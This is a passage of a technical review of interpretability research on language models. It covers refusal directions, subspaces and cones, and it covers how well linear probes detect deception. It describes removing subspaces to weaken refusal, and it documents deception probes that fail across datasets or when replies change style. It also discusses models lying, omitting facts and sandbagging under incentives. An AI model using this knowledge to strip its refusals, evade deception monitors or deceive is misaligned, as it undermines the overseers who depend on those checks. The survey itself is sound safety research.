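Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, used the overlap score to study why an edit aimed at one behaviour often changes others. They tested six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main dataset contains requests that a model might refuse, in five categories: harmful acts, copyright violations, explicit sexual content, deceptive or malicious projects, and other breaches of platform policy. They also used a set of jailbreak prompts in eight categories and a sycophancy set with five topics. They compared categories only within each dataset, so the results concern forms of one behaviour and do not compare refusal with sycophancy.

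Each refusal category has 100 requests, 60 of which are used for fitting. Sharma and colleagues put each request into two prompts, one telling the model to comply and the other telling it to refuse anything disallowed, and took the difference between the two prompts' last-token activations. They centred these differences before running PCA, so the category subspaces leave out the average shift between complying and refusing.

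The differences may vary mainly because some requests push the model harder towards refusal than others. To remove this influence, Sharma and colleagues pooled all categories, ran PCA, and picked the two components whose scores correlated best with the model's decision, measured as the log-probability of "refuse" minus that of "comply". They then projected out the subspace these two components span and kept the top two directions of what remained in each category.

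They describe the overlap before this step as high and dominated by the decision. Their averages over the last twelve layers support this only for Llama-3-8B, where removing the decision subspace lowered the overlap from 0.83 to 0.67. The overlap rose from 0.25 to 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B and from 0.30 to 0.33 in Mistral-7B.

After the removal, the overlap varied widely between pairs. At the eighth layer from the output in Gemma-2-9B, it ranged from 0.06 for harmful and explicit requests to 0.69 for deceptive and explicit ones. The ranking of pairs also changed between models. Deceptive and explicit requests scored 0.41 in Llama-3-8B and 0.12 in Mistral-7B, so the models don't seem to share a pattern of which kinds of refusal are alike. The jailbreak prompts gave a similar spread, from 0.00 to 0.68 in Gemma-2-9B.

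Some of this variation is probably noise. Sharma and colleagues resampled their training requests and repeated the whole fit to see how stable each subspace was. At the same layer, a category's overlap with its own refit averaged 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. They call the subspaces highly reproducible because these values are hundreds of times above chance. But the average overlap between different categories was 0.54, 0.31 and 0.31 in the same three models. In Mistral-7B, two different categories overlapped almost as much on average as two estimates of the same category, so a low overlap there is weak evidence that the categories use different directions.

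### Why overlap predicts side effects poorly

To test whether overlapping subspaces cause side effects, Sharma and colleagues projected out one category's subspace while the model ran, and measured the decision margin in every category. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B at the eighth layer from the output. Negative numbers mean the margin shifted away from refusal.

| Subspace removed | Harmful | Copyright | Deceptive | Explicit | Against policy |
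|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 |
| Deceptive | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 |
| Explicit | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 |
| Against policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 |

The edits were not selective. Over the last twelve layers of the three smaller models, their average effect on other categories was more than 90% as large as their effect on the target category. Weaker edits were no more selective, because the intended effect shrank along with the side effects.

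The effects were also asymmetric. Removing the against-policy subspace lowered the margin for harmful requests by 6.71, but removing the harmful subspace lowered the margin for against-policy requests by only 0.21. The overlap between two subspaces is the same in both directions, so overlap alone can't explain this difference.

The numbers within each row of the table are similar, so the effect depended mostly on which subspace Sharma and colleagues removed and only slightly on which category they tested. The pattern is even clearer in Mistral-7B. In all five categories, removing the explicit-content subspace lowered the margin by 16.2 to 17.7, while removing the harmful subspace lowered it by less than 0.4. Two categories will therefore have asymmetric effects on each other whenever the numbers in one's row are larger than those in the other's.

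One possible reason is that the projection sets an activation's component in the subspace to zero rather than to its average. If all activations share a large component along a removed direction, the projection moves activations in every category by about the same amount. Replacing the component with its average would test this.

Across category pairs and layers, the correlation between overlap and the size of the side effect was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B. Overlap accounts for about 18% of the variation in the first model and less than 5% in the others. The correlation fell to 0.02 in Llama-3-8B and −0.04 in Mistral-7B when Sharma and colleagues removed four decision components instead of two. Among the larger models, it was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, and the trend differed in Mistral-Small-24B. The comparison is imperfect because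 the overlap was computed after removing the decision components, whereas the edits used subspaces that still contained them.

The sycophancy data contain two exceptions to the pattern that subspaces with more overlap have larger effects on each other's topics when removed. In Gemma-2-9B, the subspace for science overlapped strongly with those for history (0.83) and mathematics (0.84), but removing it changed the margins for these topics by at most 0.25. The subspace for subjective opinions overlapped less with those for the four factual topics (0.24 to 0.48), yet removing it lowered their margins by more than 7.

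Sharma and colleagues propose that a second quantity, the angle between a category's subspace and the decision subspace, explains the size and direction of the effects. Removing a subspace at a smaller angle to the decision subspace should have a larger effect. They report this tendency in several of their comparisons, but the individual figures often don't fit it. In Gemma-2-9B, the deceptive subspace was 75 degrees from the decision subspace at its closest, and removing it had effects above 6.9, while the copyright subspace was only 37 degrees away, and removing it had effects below 4. In Mistral-7B, the deceptive subspace was the closest of the five, at 35 degrees, but removing it changed no margin by more than 0.6. For the larger models, they report stronger effects at larger angles in several cases in their appendix.

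As a control, Sharma and colleagues removed random planes, which had effects 147 to 319 times smaller. This rules out that removing any two directions would have the same effect. However, a random plane contains almost none of an activation's length, so removing it barely changes the activation. Removing the leading principal components of ordinary activations would have been a stricter control, of the kind Jang and colleagues used for their expression subspace.

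In Gemma-2-9B, removing one direction for a category changed that category's own margin by 2.1 on average and the other margins by 1.2. With two directions the figures were 4.3 and 3.8, and with three they were 4.2 and 5.1. Sharma and colleagues conclude that one direction is too weak a description and settle on two. But by their own measure, each added direction made the edit less selective, which is a drawback if the aim is to isolate what is particular to a category.

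They acknowledge that the estimated subspaces depend on the prompts and the category definitions, and that low-rank subspaces can miss nonlinear or higher-dimensional mechanisms. Their experiments are good evidence that such edits spill over from one category to another, but the evidence that overlap between the subspaces causes the spillover is much weaker.

### Languages and the importance of offsets

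Languages are a cleaner test because a text's language is usually obvious, there is plenty of text to fit a subspace to, and translations let researchers vary the language while keeping the content fixed.

The overlap between two modes can depend on whether a researcher subtracts each mode's mean. Suppose two modes both vary along the first axis of a three-dimensional space, with variance 4, but one is centred at (0, 3, 0) and the other at (0, 0, 3). With centring, the first component of both modes is the first axis, and the overlap is 1. Without centring, each centre's squared distance from the origin, 9, counts as variation and exceeds the variance of 4. The leading direction is then the second axis for one mode and the third axis for the other, and the overlap is 0. This would suggest that the modes have no directions in common, although they differ only in their offsets.

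*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) separated offsets from directions in XLM-R, an older model trained to fill in missing words in 100 languages. It fitted an affine subspace to each of 88 languages, and the median subspace had 335 of the model's 768 dimensions. The overlap score would be hard to interpret for subspaces this large, because two random ones would score 335/768, or 0.44.

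Chang and colleagues therefore tested the subspaces by replacing activations for a language with their projections and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Projection onto the language's own subspace raised perplexity only slightly, while projection onto another language's subspace raised it substantially. But when they shifted the other language's subspace to pass through the first language's mean, the increase was only moderate in the middle layers, so most of the apparent difference between the subspaces came from their offsets.

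A direct comparison of the languages' covariance matrices, which ignores the means, agreed with this. In layers six to eleven, the average distance between two languages was no more than the distance produced by rotating a subspace by five degrees. At layer eight, the distance between Spanish and Chinese was equivalent to a rotation of about two degrees.

The offsets affect what the model predicts. When Chang and colleagues shifted activations from one language's mean to a target language's mean and projected them onto the target language's subspace, the share of predicted tokens from the target language rose from 10% to 47%, and the share from the original language fell from 75% to 21%.

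Experiments by Punglia and colleagues on newer models indicate that languages differ in more than their offsets. If offsets were the only difference, translating a problem between two given languages would always move its activation by the same vector. The means of eleven languages differ along at most ten directions, so a ten-dimensional subspace would capture every such move completely. The subspace that described so little of the translation differences in their study used exactly these ten directions.

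They compared it with a second method, which averages the activations of a problem's translations, subtracts that average from each translation's activation, and runs PCA on what remains. This can pick up changes that recur across problems even if they aren't constant offsets. At the layers where the fit was poorest, ten of its directions captured between 29.6 and 46.2% of the translation differences on a set of school mathematics problems. In all four models this was somewhat more than the language means captured, and more than ordinary PCA did.

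At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, on a separate set of competition problems, the share captured rose from 47.9% with ten directions to 74.0% with a hundred, while a hundred random directions captured 2.8%. The effect of changing language therefore depends on the problem as well as the language. This could be true even if the languages share one subspace, because a translation also changes the wording and the way the text splits into tokens, and the resulting differences could all lie within that subspace. Punglia and colleagues pooled the languages in both methods, so their results don't show whether each language has its own directions.

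In three of their four models, projecting out the ten mean-based directions cut the accuracy of a previously trained language probe to between 24 and 36%, but left enough information for new probes to identify the language.

### Scientific topics

In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied topics instead of languages. They ran abstracts from six scientific fields through eleven models and recorded the activation just before each model would begin its reply. Within a field, fewer than 10% of the possible directions often accounted for at least 90% of the variance, though in the larger models this is still hundreds of directions.

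In Llama-3.1-8B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, a flat boundary could separate all fifteen pairs of fields without error. In the smallest GPT-2 model, it could not separate any pair without error, although the average accuracy was still 96.7%. The hardest fields to separate were closely related ones, such as computer science and electrical engineering.

Saglam and colleagues describe the topic subspaces as nearly orthogonal in the final layers, but linear separability does not establish this. A flat boundary can separate two parallel clouds of points that vary in exactly the same directions, if their centres are far enough apart. It also fails to separate two perpendicular lines that cross at the origin, like the refusals and flattering replies in the earlier example. Their test is therefore better evidence about offsets than about directions, and they leave tests of orthogonality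 to future work.

Another of their experiments points to offsets. They gave chat models the same questions with and without an instruction to think step by step, and computed the difference between the two average activations. Adding this vector at the last token made the models reason step by step without the instruction. They present the evidence as preliminary, but the result resembles what happened when Chang and colleagues shifted activations between languages.

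### Same subspace, different offsets or different directions

When researchers compare subspaces for several modes, there are three basic outcomes, and each calls for a different model.

If the modes have the same centre and the same directions, one subspace describes them all. Fitting a separate subspace to each mode would estimate the same directions several times, each time from less data. A probe fitted to one mode may still fail on another, because the overlap score ignores signs. For example, the truth axes for plain and negated statements point in opposite directions in the early layers of LLaMA-2. Their overlap is 1, but a probe fitted to one kind of statement would mistake true for false and false for true on the other.

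If the modes share their directions but have different offsets, they form parallel copies of one subspace. The languages in XLM-R's middle layers come close to this. If the modes are known, a researcher can subtract each mode's mean and fit one set of directions to all the activations. If they are unknown, a single affine subspace can still contain them all, with at most one extra dimension for each mode after the first. For example, ten parallel five-dimensional subspaces fit into fourteen dimensions. The parallel copies also form a union, and modelling them as a union excludes the empty space between them. That model needs a separate centre for each mode, but the modes can share one set of directions.

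If the directions themselves differ, there is a real case for a union with a separate subspace for each mode. The model then needs more directions, and the researcher has to estimate each mode's set from only part of the data. Sharma and colleagues' stability figures show how unreliable these estimates can be with 60 examples per mode. To justify the extra directions, the researcher should show that the overlap between modes, measured after centring, is clearly lower than the overlap between repeated estimates of a single mode.

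Real modes can fall between these cases. They may share one direction, differ in another and have separate centres. The individual principal angles are more useful here than their average, because directions with angles near zero can go into a common subspace and only the rest need to vary by mode.

Activations in perpendicular subspaces are sometimes better modelled by the sum of those subspaces, which is a single subspace, than by their union. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers can represent separate factors of their data in perpendicular subspaces. If every input has a value for every factor, the sum is the right model. Principal angles can't distinguish this case from a union, because they depend only on the subspaces and not on where the activations lie within them. A researcher also has to check whether individual activations have large components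 in several subspaces at once.

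## Refusal as one direction, several directions or a cone

Researchers have described refusal as one direction, several directions or a cone of directions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed one difference-in-means vector per chat model from harmful and harmless requests. They found that this direction controlled whether the model refused, and concluded that it was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

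Models also decline requests that are unclear or that they cannot fulfil. Later work examined whether these refusals use the same direction.

### Eleven categories of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) assembled eleven categories of prompts from four benchmarks. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

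For each category, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. The harmless prompts for ten categories came from the same pool, and those for XSTest came from XSTest itself. In Gemma-2-9B, they recorded the activations at layer 20 on the last token before the reply.

The cosines between the 55 pairs of the eleven directions range from −0.06 to 0.92 and average 0.55. Joad and colleagues call values of 0.4 to 0.6 typical, though only 18 pairs fall in that range and 26 lie above it. Three pairs are close to perpendicular, with cosines of −0.06, 0.10 and 0.13. Two of these involve the XSTest direction, so its different harmless prompts may be part of the reason.

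Sampling noise explains little of the spread. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a category's direction from different samples of 32 prompts, the average cosine between the resulting directions was 0.96 or higher. Some samples must have overlapped, because the hate-speech category had only 50 prompts, but the directions still seem far more stable than the category subspaces of Sharma and colleagues.

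The directions also fall into two groups. The average cosine is 0.71 among the seven directions for safety, policy and over-refusal, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the groups.

The categories also differ in subject matter, which could explain the differences in direction. Joad and colleagues found that every category covered many subjects. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, recomputed the directions and added them to the model's activations. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing such limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, two did not increase the target kind of refusal and three increased it only from 26 to between 30 and 33. Their conclusion that the directions mainly reflect the reason for refusing therefore depends largely on one rewrite.

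### Similar refusal rates, different reasons

Joad and colleagues also steered the models with each of the eleven directions. They tested 100 prompts that a model should decline and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the highest strength in Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on the prompts the model should decline and to at least 93% on the harmless ones, which counts as over-refusal. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob, because more refusal came with more over-refusal whichever direction they used. An exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left both rates near 50%.

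Results at this strength can't show much about how the directions differ, because a model that refuses nearly everything gives the same figures whichever direction made it refuse. At 60% of that strength, the seven directions in the safety group produced over-refusal rates of 96 to 100%, while the other four produced 47 to 71%. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves remain distinguishable at moderate strengths. Their finding is better evidence that the eleven directions share a common tendency than that they are interchangeable.

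The directions had clearer effects on the reasons the models gave for refusing. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all the refusals Joad and colleagues sampled from Gemma cited the model's own limits. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the prompt as unclear. Most directions in the safety group mainly produced refusals that cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced safety reasons.

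Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a similar change in wording in Gemma-2-9B when they kept the decision to refuse nearly constant. They used questions about the system prompt that the model already declined to answer, and added a direction computed from harmful requests. Listed words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for random directions. The experiment used only ten prompts, and the list included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide".

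### A shared core of features

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much more often each was active on prompts the model rightly refused than on harmless prompts it answered.

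The layer-20 SAE had 16,384 latents. When Joad and colleagues kept the top 1,000 for each category, 893 appeared on all eleven lists, and the lists together contained only about 1,170 distinct latents. They propose that refusal has a reusable core of shared latents and a longer tail of latents specific to a topic or a style of refusing. Each category's direction would then be a different combination of mostly shared latents.

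The figure of 893 may overstate the size of the core. Khindkar and Povarova used an SAE of the same size from the same collection, in which about 91 latents are active at once. A list of 1,000 could therefore include many latents that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, and the same uninformative latents could fill the bottom of every list. Joad and colleagues used only the top ten latents per category for steering, and the overlap among those would be a stricter test.

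It is also unclear whether a shared latent has the same meaning in every category. A language model labelled the latents from the prompts that activated them most strongly. It labelled one core latent "Commissioned public-harm communications" when given all the data, but gave the same latent a label about unsupported media when given only requests beyond a model's abilities.

### How a shared part produces a cosine of 0.5

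A shared core can be consistent with quite different directions. Suppose each category's direction is s + cₖ, where s is common to all categories and cₖ belongs to category k. Let all these parts have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. For two categories,

(s + c₁) · (s + c₂) = s · s = 1,

because all the other products are zero. Each direction has squared length 2, so the cosine between them is 1/2. More generally, if the common part has length a and the specific parts have length b, the cosine is a²/(a² + b²), which is the common part's share of the squared length. An average cosine of 0.55 would correspond to a common share of 55%.

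Eleven such directions could all work through one mechanism. If refusal depends only on an activation's component along s, a unit step along any of them raises that component by 1/√2, or about 0.71, and so would have the same effect on refusal rates. The part specific to each direction could still change the wording. Directions with a smaller common part would need a longer step to have the same effect, which might be why the group for unclear or impossible requests needed stronger steering.

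Even perpendicular directions can have a common part. For example, the truth contrasts for affirmative and negated statements both contain the general truth direction, but they are perpendicular when the general and polarity-sensitive directions are equally long.

The common part may also come from the harmless prompts rather than from refusal. Suppose the average activations for several refusal categories are perpendicular unit vectors c₁, c₂, …, and the average for harmless prompts is a unit vector b perpendicular to all of them. The difference-in-means vectors c₁ − b and c₂ − b again have a cosine of 1/2, but only because b is subtracted from both. Joad and colleagues used the same harmless pool for ten categories, so some of the similarity they found could come from this shared baseline.

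### Separate controls for each kind of refusal

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave each kind of refusal its own controls instead of a shared baseline. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, and the prompts in each set share a topic and format. One prompt asks for information the model can't have, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something it shouldn't provide. The other two are minimally edited versions of these that the model should answer. They computed separate average differences for knowledge and safety refusals.

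The cosine similarity between the two directions, measured at the layer where it was highest, was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. This is good evidence that the similarity doesn't depend on a shared set of harmless prompts, though choosing the best layer biases the values upward.

Son and colleagues then split each of the two unit-length directions into a "common" part along their bisector and a perpendicular remainder. The common parts had lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainders 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths add no evidence beyond the cosines, because the cosine between two unit vectors determines both. Even two perpendicular directions would have common parts of length 0.71.

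They also trained probes on each kind of refusal. The probes trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge prompts with 80 to 86% accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63% on the safety prompts. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the common part. A badly placed threshold could also produce the asymmetry, because a probe's accuracy depends on its constant as well as its direction. Measuring AUROC would have avoided this problem, since it does not depend on the constant.

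They propose that a model computes the decision to refuse before the reason for it. As evidence, they measured how far each kind of refusal moved activations along the final layer's knowledge-specific remainder. Both values stayed near zero through most of the network and separated sharply in the last layers. But the remainders of 0.32 to 0.39 come from the first half of the network, so the two kinds of refusal already differ there, along other directions.

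Khindkar and Povarova favour the view that the model uses two separate circuits to refuse harmful requests and questions about itself. They fitted a direction for each kind of refusal against the same ten ordinary questions, and the two directions had a cosine of 0.25. To check that the shared questions hadn't created this geometry, they fitted another classifier to separate the two kinds of refusal directly. On that classifier, harmful requests scored 81 on average, questions about the model −78, and the ordinary questions 3.

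A shared mechanism would give the same result. If ordinary questions lie at the origin and the two kinds of refusal at s + c₁ and s + c₂, the line between the refusals runs along c₁ − c₂. The common part s is perpendicular to this line, so it does not affect the scores, and the ordinary questions fall in the middle. Khindkar and Povarova also argue from the depths at which edits along each direction had effects, but two detectors at different depths could still feed one later mechanism.

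Cosines also depend on how and where researchers measure them. Khindkar and Povarova fitted a linear classifier and a difference-in-means vector to the same harmful and ordinary prompts, and the two directions had a cosine of only 0.68. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe direction and an SAE latent's direction share one causal channel even though they are 81 degrees apart. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found a cosine of about −0.01 between the refusal directions for English and Bashkir at layer 30. The Bashkir signal peaked later, around layers 35 to 40, so a comparison at one layer may miss a similarity between the directions at each language's own peak.

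### Cones of refusal directions

A polyhedral cone is the set of all combinations of a few fixed directions with non-negative weights. If b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular, they span a plane, and their cone is the quarter of that plane between them. The point 2b₁ + 3b₂ is in both the plane and the cone, but −b₁ and b₁ − b₂ are only in the plane. A cone of five perpendicular directions fills 1/32 of the subspace they span.

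Cones suit interventions because the sign of a direction matters. If adding b₁ makes refusal more likely, adding −b₁ should make it less likely. A cone can contain b₁ without −b₁, but a subspace that contains one contains both. Unlike a union of lines, a cone also contains every sum of its members, so modelling refusal as a cone implies that combinations of the directions also make refusal more likely.

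Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such cones in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They used gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to find directions that influenced refusal but left the model's behaviour on harmless requests largely unchanged. They required the directions to be perpendicular and optimised random mixtures of them as well as the directions themselves.

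They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions sampled from a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and in the Qwen2.5 family this decline was faster in the smaller models. The figure of five therefore depends on how much weakening is judged acceptable, and is not a count of separate parts in the network. The search also requires the basis directions to be at right angles, so those angles are not evidence that the model separates kinds of refusal.

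One linear mechanism can produce part of this pattern. Suppose the decision to refuse depends only on the activation's component along s, and s is an equal mixture of five perpendicular unit vectors, each with weight 1/√5. A unit step along any of the five then raises the component by 0.45, and a unit step in any other direction in their cone raises it by more. With two vectors instead of five, the smallest increase is 0.71. In this case, steps along the cone's edges always have the smallest effect, and that effect shrinks as the cone's dimension grows. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that the edges tended to fail first.

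This account explains their other test less well, where they projected directions out instead of adding them. If an activation lies along s, projecting out one of the five vectors lowers its component along s by only a fifth. The effects they found along individual directions therefore suggest something more complicated than one linear readout, though not necessarily a separate mechanism for each direction.

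A cone describes which edits influence refusal, whereas the unions and sums of subspaces discussed so far describe where activations lie. The cone's basis directions need not correspond to categories such as hate speech or incomplete requests.

### Representational independence

Changing an activation along one direction can change its component along a perpendicular direction at the next layer. Suppose a layer adds twice an activation's first coordinate to its second, so that (1, 1) becomes (1, 3). If a researcher sets the first coordinate to zero before the layer, the second coordinate is 1 afterwards instead of 3.

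Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction between a difference-in-means refusal direction and a second direction they had constrained to be perpendicular to it. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if projecting out either one doesn't change the other's cosine similarity with the activations at any layer considered.

Wollschläger and colleagues added a penalty for violating this condition to their search. They found several directions that nearly met the condition and still influenced refusal, but each additional direction tended to be weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, editing several of these directions together had a larger effect than editing one, which is better evidence that they contribute separately than the right angles between them alone. The researchers conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

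The condition concerns only how strongly activations express the two directions, so both could still act on a third direction that the test doesn't track. Wollschläger and colleagues applied the penalty only to the first 90% of layers, because applying it nearer the output constrained the model's replies too much. They also optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which they acknowledge may have limited their ability to find fully distinct mechanisms. Directions that stay independent through most of the network could therefore still produce refusal through a shared final step.

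## Probes for deception across different kinds of deception

A model can deceive by making something up, by leaving something out, or by agreeing with a claim it would otherwise reject. If all kinds of deception shared one direction in activation space, a probe that learned this direction from one kind should detect the others. Probes trained on one kind often fail to detect the others, and some rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. These failures could have several different causes, in the model or in the data.

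### Training on one kind and testing on another

Most deception probes use logistic regression. The researcher records an activation h for each honest or deceptive reply, either at one token or averaged over the reply. Training finds a vector w and a constant b that make the score w · h + b high for deceptive replies and low for honest ones. The researcher then applies the same w and b to a dataset with another kind of deception. Doing this for every pair of datasets gives a transfer matrix.

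Poor transfer has three possible explanations. The activations may hold no information about the new kind of deception, at least at the probed layer. They may hold it along a direction other than w. Or w may correspond to a feature that merely accompanied deception in the training set, such as the wording of an instruction. Training a new probe on the new dataset tests the first explanation, but if that probe succeeds, either of the other two could still be right.

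A probe can rank lies below honest replies in a new dataset even when lying has the same effect on the activations as in the training set, so an AUROC far below 0.5 is not evidence that a model has opposed directions for two kinds of deception. Suppose every lie shifts the activation by 1 along the first axis. In the training set, the lies also follow an instruction to lie, which shifts them by 3 along the second axis, so the difference in means is (1, 3). In the new dataset, the honest replies follow an unusual instruction, which shifts them by 1 along the second axis, so lies differ from them by (1, −1). The probe then gives lies a score of 1 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2 relative to honest replies.

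### How much detection varies

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on simple factual statements rather than the model's own lies. Each statement appeared twice as the model's reply, once after a system prompt asking for honesty and once after a system prompt asking for dishonesty, and they trained the probes to identify which prompt preceded it. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probes couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

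A probe based on a generic pair of prompts had an AUROC of 0.984 on a game in which the model tries to convince a user of something, but 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they know. Natarajan and colleagues wrote sixteen more specific pairs for kinds of deception such as evasion, concealment and forgery. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, while using the one pair that did best on a validation sample raised it to 0.721. They conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them and use probes aimed at those.

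Picking the best of sixteen probes after seeing the results would raise the average even if the probes differed only by chance. To check, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance, so part of the advantage is real. They also generated a test set for each of the sixteen kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the generic one on twelve of these sets but was among the three best on only eight. The kind of deception named in the training prompt is therefore only a rough guide to what a probe detects.

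In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) built transfer matrices for four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The three datasets contain false answers to factual questions, deception in role-play, and replies that contradict the model's own beliefs. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models.

| Trained on | 4B: questions | 4B: role-play | 4B: beliefs | 27B: questions | 27B: role-play | 27B: beliefs |
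|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| Beliefs | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.000 | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Kumar decided in advance that a universal direction would have to give an AUROC of at least 0.90 on every dataset other than the one it was trained on. None of the 24 transfers across the four models reached 0.90, so Kumar rejects a universal direction for all four. The result shows that training on one dataset doesn't find a universal direction, but one could still exist.

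Each probe used the layer that worked best for its own training data, which might have put it at a disadvantage on other data. When Kumar retrained the probes in the two larger models at the layer best suited to the target, transfer became slightly worse on average. But the averages in this check don't match the transfer scores in the table. For the largest model, the check gives an average of 0.602 before retraining, whereas the six scores in the table average 0.42.

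### Is the information there?

Few of these failures happen because the activations lack information about deception. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Kumar's probes did almost as well on the kind of deception they were trained on.

To locate information about deception more precisely, Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 role-play replies labelled honest or deceptive. On full activations, the probe scored 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it had to report the trade, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task).

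New probes trained on the target data, but restricted to the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading sets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The main directions of variation in the role-play data therefore contain enough information to detect the other kinds of deception, but training on role-play gave those directions the wrong weights for this.

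High scores for probes trained on the target data don't show that those probes detect deception itself. Honest and deceptive replies in one dataset may also differ in length, tone or subject, and a probe trained on that dataset can use any of these differences. A hundred dimensions can capture many such features, so a comparison with 100 random directions would show whether the role-play components produce better probes than random directions do.

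### Instructions, templates and styles

Part of Kumar's data tests unusually directly whether a probe detects deception or something that accompanies it. Gemma often answered the factual questions correctly even when the system prompt told it to lie, so 29 to 41% of the replies labelled deceptive, depending on the model, contained the right answer. In the two models where Kumar scored these failed lies separately, the probe detected them as well as it detected real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. The probe had apparently learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. Kumar notes that it could also be detecting an intention to deceive, which these data can't distinguish from the instruction.

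Detection also got worse when Kumar told the 27-billion-parameter model to answer in different styles, such as those of a pirate, a poet or a small child, with the average AUROC falling to 0.485. A probe trained with four of the eight styles scored 0.983 on the other four, and Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the whole problem. However, this second experiment used a different layer, where a probe trained without any styles already scored 0.921 on the same four, so varied training data account for only a small part of the recovery.

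A probe can also transfer well by detecting something other than deception. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes on a small Qwen model reached an AUROC of 1.000 on every transfer between three subject areas, but all the lies came from one template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight published linear probes and found that they differed mainly in the composition of their training data.

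Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies a model was instructed to tell with lies it chose to tell. In both settings, the system prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a scenario and a fact, and the user asked about the fact. In the instructed setting, the prompt also instructed the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit. In the spontaneous setting, it gave the model a reason to deceive, such as the fines that would follow an honest accident report. A judge model classified the spontaneous replies as honest answers, fabrications or omissions.

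Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive replies) of 0.980 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached 0.893 on spontaneous deception, but only when Luikham trained them on the last token of the prompt and applied them to the replies. This was modestly below the 0.934 reached by a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception.

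Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that its noisier labels kept the probe from relying on features of the setting. A simpler explanation is that instructed prompts reveal the label. Spontaneous prompts contained an incentive to deceive whether or not the model then deceived, and a probe on the last prompt token reached only 0.530, so a probe trained in that setting had to learn from the replies.

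Probes transferred less well when they had to identify the kind of deception than when they only had to separate honest from deceptive replies. A probe trained on instructed replies to tell honesty, fabrication and omission apart recognised only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest replies. When the probe was trained on spontaneous replies and tested on instructed ones, accuracy was at least 92% for all three. The high score on honest replies suggests that the probe trained on instructed replies classified many deceptive replies as honest. Badly placed thresholds could be the cause, as with Son and colleagues' refusal probes, even if the directions still separated the three groups.

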